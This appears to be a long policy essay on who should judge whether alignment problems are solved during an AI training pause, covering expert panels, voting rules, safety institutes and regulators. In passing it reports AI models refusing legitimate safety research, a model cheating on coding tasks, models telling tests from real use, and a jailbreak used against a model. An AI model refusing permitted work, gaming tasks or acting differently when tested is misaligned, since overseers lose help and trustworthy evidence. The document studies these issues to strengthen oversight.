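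In either case, evaluators may learn less. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Employees who don't know which messages are allowed may not send any. The open letter's protection from retaliation would not help them because it covers only the evaluators. METR has since hired Greenblatt, who now has a dispute with OpenAI, so anyone relying on METR's assessment of the company would want to know whether he worked on it.

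### Appointing a judge from a small pool

A pause agreement can't require judges who have never worked for a developer or taken money from one, because too few qualified people would remain. But it can stop people with such ties from controlling the verdict.

The parties should first set up an appointments office that no developer controls. Every developer under the pause would pay into the office's fund in advance, in proportion to the computing power it uses for training, and could not withdraw its share if it disliked a ruling. The cost need not be an obstacle, since METR's $71 million is about 0.014 per cent of the $517 billion that Anthropic's recent computing agreements may be worth.

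The office then opens a register of experts. Each expert publishes a list of their jobs, fees, grants, computing credits and shares over five years, along with any public position on the pause and any work on the method under review or its rivals. The office excludes anyone who works for a developer, owns shares in one, is discussing a job or sale with one, or helped create the method or a direct competitor to it. It also excludes anyone whose job or funding depends on the pause continuing. Experts with older ties are eligible, but the office limits how many of them can vote together.

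Suppose 16 experts remain, and ten have past ties to developers. If the office draws five names at random, people with ties will form a majority about 76 per cent of the time. The office should therefore draw two names from those ten and three from the other six. If the six become too busy or too well known to the developers, it can recruit statisticians, computer security experts and safety engineers. Specialists with closer ties can give evidence and answer questions without voting.

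Each judge has a deadline and receives a fixed fee whatever the verdict. If the panel finds a claim "not shown", the office draws a new panel when the claimant returns, so the first panel earns no second fee by sending the claim back. The fund also pays for the judges' computing power and for their legal defence if someone sues them over a ruling.

For two years after they serve, the judges may not accept work, shares or grants from any developer or from the body that runs the pause. Some good researchers would refuse the job on those terms, so the fund should pay them a retainer for the two years.

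The developer gives its staff a written list of what they may tell the judges and through which channels, and agrees not to punish anyone who follows it. If it wants to dismiss an employee who has spoken to the judges, it must first show the office its reasons in confidence. The office can't veto the dismissal, but it can tell the judges if it thinks the developer has removed a witness. The office also has another team rerun a random fifth of the tests, and sends some randomly chosen cases to a second panel that has not seen the first verdict.

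## Expert panels: appointing them and ruling when they disagree

An appointments office can keep out people who stand to gain from a verdict, but honest experts may still disagree. Somebody has to decide who goes on the register, what the judges get to see, and whether a six-to-three vote counts as a yes. There are few precedents. One panel had the power to rule, but its verdict seems to have stopped mattering within six months. Another only writes reports, and a third kind has remained only a proposal since the 1960s.

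### The panel that was to verify AGI

OpenAI (2025) announced terms in October under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

A lot of money depended on the panel's verdict, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. A positive verdict would therefore benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. Under the announced terms, the panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had chosen to make, so it could not rule that AGI had arrived if OpenAI had not declared it.

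The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had given no clear definition of AGI, had given no criteria for the panel and had not said who would sit on it. An earlier definition was much easier to apply. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that under a 2023 agreement AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Financial evidence could nearly settle whether that had happened, although the test has little to do with general intelligence. The panel's question was closer to what people meant by AGI but much harder to settle, which is another example of Finke's trade-off between accuracy and verifiability.

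In April 2026 the companies amended the deal. Revenue payments now run through 2030, subject to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison infers that the AGI clause is dead, as does Directions on Microsoft (2026). They are probably right, since a verdict would no longer stop the payments.

OpenAI said the change made the partnership simpler and more predictable, and that may have been the only reason for it. But if two parties can rewrite a contract, they can also remove the judge it appoints. The parties to a pause could do the same, so their agreement should at least forbid them to abolish or replace the panel while a claim is pending.

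### A panel that reports and a court that never opened

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It assesses evidence for governments and has no power to rule on anything. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and covered seven domains, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, said there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

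The panel's 40 members worked quickly, publishing a brief on the Hugging Face attack in September, about two months after it happened. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the brief concluded that stopping this attack gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. A government deciding whether to keep a pause in place would want to read the brief, but could not learn from it whether Larkfield's training method works.

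In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a procedure closer to a ruling, which became known as the science court. Advocates for each side of a technical dispute would state the facts they relied on and cross-examine one another. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no part in the dispute. They would rule only on the contested facts and leave policy to elected officials. In 1976 a US presidential advisory group recommended trying the idea, but the science court never became a standing institution.

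Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, because deciding how much evidence is enough partly means deciding which mistake would be worse. They also thought cross-examination rewards skilled advocates more than correct ones, and that an official verdict could make a question look settled while scientists were still working on it.

A pause agreement can meet some of these objections. If the parties settle the burden of proof before anyone brings a claim, the judges don't have to choose which mistake is worse. An expiry date keeps the verdict from becoming permanent. The worry about advocates is harder to address, though it matters less if the judges can order a new test when advocates contradict each other.

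### Who nominates

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel, but most of the selection happened earlier. Two UN agencies and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. About one in 65 got a seat. In a process like this, the people who draw up the shortlist have more influence over who is chosen than the people who vote on it.

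In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the Secretary-General shortlisted candidates for the panel and member states appointed its members. They ask whether states can also filter what the panel writes, as happens with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

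A panel that issues rulings can keep the states' approval of experts separate from its verdicts by having states approve the register of experts before there is any claim to judge. After that, states have no say in who hears a particular case or in the verdict. A state that distrusts the whole register can refuse to sign the agreement, which is better than rejecting a verdict later.

The claimant and the objectors could also each strike one or two names from the register without giving a reason, much as lawyers do with jurors. Each side would probably strike the other's most capable supporters. The panel would lose some knowledge, but those people could still give evidence, and the losing side would find it harder to say that the panel was stacked against it.

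### How far apart the experts are

Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts about the risks of AI and how best to address them would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Opinions vary widely even among people who have spent years on AI safety.

Some experts now think alignment is nearly solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks current strategies will be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. One reason for such optimism is that models gain a good understanding of human values from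 their training text. Another is that new models improve on old ones in small steps, so developers can learn from their mistakes.

Others agree with much of this but draw a different conclusion. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also values working in small steps but told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt said using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. In September Evan Hubinger, who says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

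The two camps mostly agree about today's models but disagree about whether the encouraging results will hold as models become more capable. Judges from both could plausibly accept the same claim about models no more capable than current ones. If the claim covers superhuman models, many judges will have decided before they review the evidence. A panel that keeps splitting may have been asked too broad a question, and it should be able to send the claim back for narrower wording.

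### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of whether people who disagree about AI risk come to agree if they argue for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran it with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and two specialists. Both groups read, forecast and argued online and by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

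At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Many participants said something other than the arguments they heard during the project had changed their estimates.

The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

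The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. They suggest this shouldn't be too surprising, because people who knew of a question that would settle their dispute would already disagree less.

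The percentages are out of date and come from only 22 people. The more useful finding for a panel is that the two groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. A commenter on the post suggested that this difference came from the positions rather than the people holding them, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who doesn't. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Judges would disagree in the same way if someone objected to Larkfield's method on theoretical grounds and nobody had yet made it fail.

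*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, supports the diagnosis. It traces the disputes mainly to different causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence and control, rather than to conflicting morals. That is mildly encouraging, since a judge can test a forecast but not a moral value. But a draft treaty that Finke cites would lift its limits only after an "established consensus" that alignment methods work. If eight weeks of argument barely changed 22 volunteers' minds, that condition could keep a pause in place for a very long time, whatever the evidence showed.

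### Same evidence, different verdicts

Two judges can agree about every piece of evidence and still vote differently. Suppose one starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that Larkfield's method works, and the other starts at 90 per cent. Both think the test results are ten times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. The first judge should move to about 53 per cent and the second to about 99 per cent. If a yes vote requires 95 per cent confidence, only the second votes yes. To convince the first judge, the results would have to be at least 171 times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't.

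The panel should therefore ask each judge for two estimates. The first, made before seeing the evidence, is how likely the claim is to be true. The second, made afterwards, is how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the judges' second estimates match, more argument about the tests is pointless, because the judges differ only in their first estimates. If the second estimates differ, the panel knows which results to look at again.

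### Filling the seats and stepping aside

The choice of which fields to draw panelists from can influence a panel's verdict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worried, or worried people may seek it out, and a survey can't easily distinguish the two. Either way, a panel of machine-learning professors would probably start with different views from a panel of safety researchers, even though both groups are AI experts.

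The parties should settle the mix of fields in the agreement, before anyone knows whom it will favour. For a claim about reward hacking, the panel needs people who understand how training rewards work, people who attack models for a living, and at least one statistician. It also needs both judges who doubt the claim and judges who believe it. To identify them, the probability each candidate writes down in advance that the claim is true is a better guide than reputation. A panel of nine might have two judges who start below 30 per cent, two who start above 70 per cent and five in between. Candidates could misstate their probabilities to win a seat, so the office should compare these with what the candidates have published.

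Some panel judges will still have to step aside from particular claims, for example if they supervised the student who invented the method. The declarations on the register should reveal such ties. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel, which named its donors, published no declarations of its members' individual interests, though they say this is not evidence of capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had links to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

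Recusals can make a true claim much less likely to pass if the number of yes votes required stays the same. Suppose a claim needs seven yes votes from nine judges, each of whom is right 80 per cent of the time. A true claim then passes about 74 per cent of the time. If two judges step aside and nobody replaces them, the other seven have to be unanimous, and the chance falls to 21 per cent. An objector could therefore greatly reduce a sound claim's chance of passing by getting two judges disqualified. To prevent this, the office should draw two or three alternates at the start and have them hear all the evidence.

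### What the judges see and what they write

The UN panel has to work largely with what others publish. Tucker and colleagues note that its report warns against safety assessments by the companies that build the systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. A panel can't do much about this if it has no power to order tests. To rule on whether a subproblem has been solved, it needs a budget for new tests and the evaluators' unredacted reports.

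It may help to give judges different material to read first. If all nine begin with the same 40-page summary, they will all miss whatever its author missed. Two could instead start with the raw records, and two others with the strongest objections, before the whole panel sees everything.

Each judge should write a provisional opinion before the first discussion. In the forecasting project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Judges are also likely to be swayed by their peers, and a written opinion makes it harder for them to move towards the majority view without noticing.

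The UN panel's report says that "no member endorses every point", so readers know there was disagreement but can't tell who disagreed or about what. Tucker and colleagues think an independent panel exists in large part to make such disputes visible, and they found no clear account of how the UN panel decides what to write when it has no consensus. In a ruling, each dissenter should say which step of the majority's reasoning fails and what evidence would change their mind. The majority should reply in writing before the final vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing about companies, point out that an objection needs to come early enough to change something, because one logged after the decision shows only that somebody heard it.

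### Nine votes and a shared blind spot

Suppose nine judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, whether the claimed solution is true or false, and their errors are independent. A simple majority then accepts a true solution with probability 0.98 and a false one with probability 0.02. If seven votes are required, the panel almost never accepts a false solution, but it rejects about a quarter of the true ones. Unanimity is too strict, because all nine judges would accept a true solution only 13 per cent of the time.

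The weak point of an expert panel is that its judges may not be independent. Alignment researchers read the same papers and use the same tests, so if one of them misses a flaw, the rest may miss it too. If a shared mistaken assumption makes all nine judges vote the wrong way one time in ten, the panel will be wrong at least that often.

| Yes votes needed | True solution passes | False solution passes | True solution passes, with blind spot | False solution passes, with blind spot |
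|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.74 | 0.0003 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 9 of 9 | 0.13 | 0.0000005 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Without the shared blind spot, requiring seven of the nine votes instead of five makes false acceptance about 60 times less likely. With it, the same change lowers the risk only from 12 per cent to 10 per cent, and no stricter rule lowers it further. When the judges share a blind spot, a false solution gets all nine votes, so it is accepted under any rule that can accept a solution at all. Appointing 99 judges would not help either if they all shared the blind spot.

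In the same example, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. If a true solution and a false one were equally likely before the vote, the solution is 99.9 per cent likely to be true after a seven-to-two vote in favour, but only about 55 per cent likely after a nine-to-nothing vote. This is because nine independent judges would seldom agree completely, while nine judges with a shared blind spot always do in the example. Real blind spots don't always produce unanimity, and on an easy question unanimity is normal. Still, when a hard claim gets nine quick yes votes, the office should ask what the judges have in common. The vote count can't correct for a shared blind spot, so the office would need different judges or different evidence.

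### Ruling when the panel splits

A supermajority is the simplest way to handle disagreement. If acceptance requires seven votes out of nine, the panel can accept a claim over the objections of two determined sceptics, and two determined enthusiasts can't get one accepted on their own. Even if there is no blind spot, about a quarter of true solutions will fail the first time. That is tolerable if the panel reports a failed claim as "not shown" rather than "refuted".

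Some people would go further and give named sceptics a veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Whether a veto suits an alignment panel depends on what the sceptics can see that others can't. If a claim needs a majority of the nine judges, including both of two named sceptics, and the sceptics are right 80 per cent of the time like the other judges, a true solution passes with probability 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.006. The seven-vote rule passes more true solutions and fewer false ones.

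But suppose the other seven judges share the one-in-ten blind spot and the two sceptics don't. Under the seven-vote rule, a false solution still passes about 10 per cent of the time, because those seven votes are enough to pass it. With the veto, it passes less than 1 per cent of the time. The veto is worth having only if the sceptics think differently from the other judges, rather than just being more pessimistic.

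The danger of a veto is that a sceptic might never vote yes. A launch controller who says "no-go" can usually point to a reading, so engineers can check it and fix the problem, whereas a sceptic may have only a conviction that something will go wrong. The agreement could therefore let the veto only delay the decision. The sceptic would name a test they expect the solution to fail, the office would pay for it, and the veto would lapse if the solution passed.

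A panel can also publish its disagreement without ruling on it, which is honest and better than a compromise statement that nobody quite believes. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains why a single probability can hide too much. If a die is known to have a star on one face and none on two others, and the remaining three are unknown, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. If a panel said "one in three", readers could not tell how much of that was chance and how much was ignorance.

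A panel could report its split in a similar way. Suppose three judges think the claim has been shown, four think the evidence doesn't settle it and two think it has been refuted. Reporting that three of nine accept the claim and two reject it gives a government more information than reporting "33 per cent". But if a pause ends on the panel's verdict, the government needs a yes or a no. If the panel publishes only its split, the government has to turn that into an answer itself, and it will be tempted to choose the one that suits its policy. The panel should therefore publish a ruling along with the split.

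The most promising approach is to have both camps agree on the tests before anyone sees the results. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The forecasting project had a much harder task, because nobody can test in eight weeks whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, whereas people can measure whether a model cheats on fewer than one coding task in 1,000.

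Suppose one of Larkfield's researchers and one of its critics design the test together. Each writes down the result they expect. If both expect the model to pass, the test can't settle their disagreement, and they need a harder one. The critic may want tasks from a kind of programming that wasn't in the model's training, with no visible grader. They agree on 3,000 such tasks. If the model never cheats, they can be 95 per cent confident that its true cheating rate on tasks like these is below about one in 1,000, and the critic has promised in writing to accept that.

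One test may not persuade both sides. The two groups of forecasters mostly cared about different questions, and the institute concluded that answering one group's question would often leave the other unpersuaded. The panel could let each side choose half of the tests and require the solution to pass them all, but both sides might still overlook the same flaw. A critic can also go back on a promise, though doing so in public is embarrassing.

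These methods work better together. The camps agree on tests, and the panel rules by at least seven votes to two and publishes any dissents with its verdict. A sceptic can demand one further test but can't block the claim indefinitely.

### Do the judges understand what they accept?

A judge can vote for an argument without understanding it. She may be short of time or not know the mathematics, or an AI system may have written a safety case that reads well but has a flaw. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who made it understood the system. They think hurried schedules and AI-generated documents have weakened that link.

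Their remedy includes a "personal understanding statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision, and why it was framed that way. For each, she must show that she can trace the reasoning, explain it in her own words, predict the effect of a change, challenge the reasoning, and say how it would need revising. In one proposed test, she is given a plausible machine-generated argument and has to find the flaw in it. In another, she defends the case without help from AI.

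Nobody can master every part of a large case, so the statement separates what she understands herself from what she takes on trust. She may take a part on trust if she knows what it does in the argument and can say why its author should be believed. She also lists what she doesn't understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item.

This matters more for a panel than for a single executive, because requiring many votes can give less protection against error when judges trust one another's verdicts. Suppose six of the nine judges can't follow the evidence about a model's internals and vote with the one specialist who can, giving her control of seven votes. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, the seven-vote rule accepts a false solution about 20 per cent of the time, against 0.03 per cent for nine equally accurate judges who decide independently. The published vote could still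 be eight to one, which would look reassuring.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on an invented robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. Its safety team could not justify deploying the agent as planned, so they widened the system under review to include more safeguards and changed the decision to one about investing in further controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements made the researchers admit to gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the case. That is encouraging, but the researchers played all the roles, and nobody has yet taken the tests they devised. They also leave open how long a chain of trust can be, as when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the engineers.

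A panel could start with the register, which takes almost no effort. Before the vote, each judge marks the steps of the argument she is taking on trust and names the person she trusts. If the verdict depends on a step for which most of the judges trust the same colleague, the office brings in a second specialist who has not spoken to the first. If the two disagree, or if no second specialist can follow the step, the panel should rule the claim "not shown".

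## Government safety institutes, regulators and courts

Unlike an expert panel, a government could force a developer to hand over its logs and to keep a training run switched off. In late 2026, though, the officials who understood AI models best mostly had no legal powers, and most of the officials who did have them couldn't test a model themselves.

### Who can test, ask and forbid

The power to test lets a government body run experiments on a model. The power to demand information lets it obtain, under threat of a penalty, things that testing can't show, such as training records. The power to forbid lets it keep a model off the market or stop a training run. A body could hold all three powers without being the one that decides whether a research subproblem has been solved.

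| Body | Test | Demand information | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | If the developer agrees | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISI | Relies mainly on voluntary cooperation | Has used export controls to restrict access |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, on the European market |
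| California's attorney general | No testing body | By subpoena | By asking a court for an order |

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give it early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But no one at the companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has no regulatory powers either, though it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their summer models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

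In its formal powers, the EU AI Office comes closest to a public adjudicator. The European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not help much with a model that an American company is still training.

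Some American states have turned to regulating AI auditors. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. Illinois has its own audit measure, SB 315. Enrolment would help an appointments office find candidates, but it wouldn't guarantee good audits, since Gujarat's auditors had certificates too. Protection from lawsuits would give developers another reason to look for a lenient certifier.

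### Washington's summer of approvals

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a release. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later the government barred non-citizens from using it or Mythos, the version without safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow but built a system to block it, and the government lifted the ban on 30 June.

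CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, and that senior White House figures, cabinet members and business leaders fought over it among themselves.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, at the government's request, first to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sources told Tom's Hardware that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. In July the Commerce Department reportedly approved a broad launch after CAISI tested the model and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. Reuters, whose report appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI gets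 US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model*, could not verify this account.

The framework for these reviews is officially voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, sees no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. That was enough to delay GPT-5.6 for two weeks, but a pause needs a firmer basis, because a minister who can hold back a model informally can release it just as easily. It is also unclear whether export controls, which govern who may have access to a technology, could stop a company from training a model domestically.

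### A review that outsiders can't read

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* complains that outsiders don't know the criteria, which companies the framework covers or how the government chooses the "trusted partners" who get early access.

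Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents and received 132 pages. After receiving them, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in the framework. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

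A columnist in Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide yet because the science is young and hardly anyone expects a model to be certifiable as "safe". On this account, the review mainly gives officials early knowledge of what is coming, including hacking abilities they may want to use themselves. That may well be true, but if so, approval under the framework doesn't establish that a model is safe, and a developer shouldn't be able to cite it as if it did.

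De Mooy points to older export rules that handled the problem better. Under them, the government published the encryption key lengths and computing speeds that triggered a review, but kept its assessment methods classified. An alignment adjudicator could similarly publish the claim, the pass mark, the burden of proof and the verdict, and keep only the test tasks secret. It would have to hide those anyway, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

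### What governments have said about alignment

Most government testing measures what malicious users could do with a model. CAISI's agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the White House reportedly held back GPT-5.6 over concerns about hacking. Alignment is a separate question, because a model's skill at hacking doesn't show whether it would try to hack without permission.

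The Commerce Department reportedly approved the launch of GPT-5.6, but that approval doesn't show that reward hacking was under control. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR reported that Sol, the most powerful version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI seemed to be catching the misbehaviour, but it warned that future models might hide it better. The department may still have had good reasons to approve the launch.

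The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models, and the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of loss of control. The EU's AI Office could therefore ask a developer for evidence about subversion without new legislation, provided the model falls under the Act.

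In a published case study, Britain's AISI directly tested an alignment property: whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. Its researchers extended Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays out scenarios to probe another, with a set-up designed to look like real work at a developer. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the kind of task, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement.

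The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as its direction or their own involvement in training. When asked, both models could distinguish tests from real use at least some of the time. The researchers listed this awareness and the range of scenarios they covered as limitations.

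On this evidence, an adjudicator could accept the narrow claim that the four models did not sabotage research in these scenarios. The claim that they never would is "not shown". The parties would also have to decide in advance whether the claim's wording covers refusals, because a model that openly declines safety work isn't sabotaging it in secret, but a developer relying on that model to help align its successor would still lack that help.

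### Auditors without a law

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

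The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The Accord has still had some effect, since OpenAI has cited it in engaging its embedded evaluators.

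An auditor under the Accord assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. Suppose Larkfield intends its monitor to flag deleted files, and the monitor flags every one. The auditor can truthfully report that the control works even if the model cheats in a way Larkfield never thought to monitor. To judge alignment, someone outside the company also has to ask whether Larkfield chose the right controls.

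The Accord could still become stronger. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor and put CAISI in charge of licensing the auditors. Transformer reports that the companies would still not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

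### Is a government a good judge?

Of the candidates, only a government can fine a developer for withholding evidence. It can also give its judges security clearance to see classified findings about a model's hacking skills. Two companies can't remove the government from the role by amending a contract. There is also precedent for giving a government the whole job. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how in some industries a regulator both reviews the developer's safety case and makes the decision. The system counts as unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and the same default should apply during a pause.

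People also favour a public judge because it owns no shares in the developer, but that may change. OpenAI has reportedly considered giving the US government a 5 per cent stake, under a proposal in which other developers would give similar stakes. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the stake in OpenAI alone would be worth $50 billion, more than 3,000 times CAISI's funding of about $15 million this year. An appointments office would disqualify a private judge who held a tiny fraction of that stake.

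Governments have a financial interest in AI companies even when they own no shares. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. To its credit, California sued OpenAI anyway, but the state's budget depends on the two companies and would lose revenue if a verdict kept them from training.

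Specialists are scarce as well. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought regulators still had to build the capacity to review safety cases effectively. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But METR's recent commitments total $71 million, nearly five times CAISI's funding this year. A bill before Congress in the summer would have raised that funding only to $20 million. With so few people and no right to demand access, an institute has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

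The more serious objection is political direction. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over CAISI, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. An adjudicator treated like this could not credibly judge any company, because its rulings would look like political rewards or punishments.

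A statute could solve part of this problem by giving the head of the institute a fixed term, guaranteeing the budget for the length of the pause and requiring the institute to publish every verdict on a set date. It could also place the institute outside the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. It would have to require developers to grant access. Ministers could keep the power to decide whether training restarts, as long as they had to publish their reasons whenever they went against the institute's verdict.

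### California takes OpenAI to court

Courts judge safety claims after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and what his office calls at least 80 such incidents. His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards when it knew they were dangerous. The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which means interfering with the public's safety or rights.

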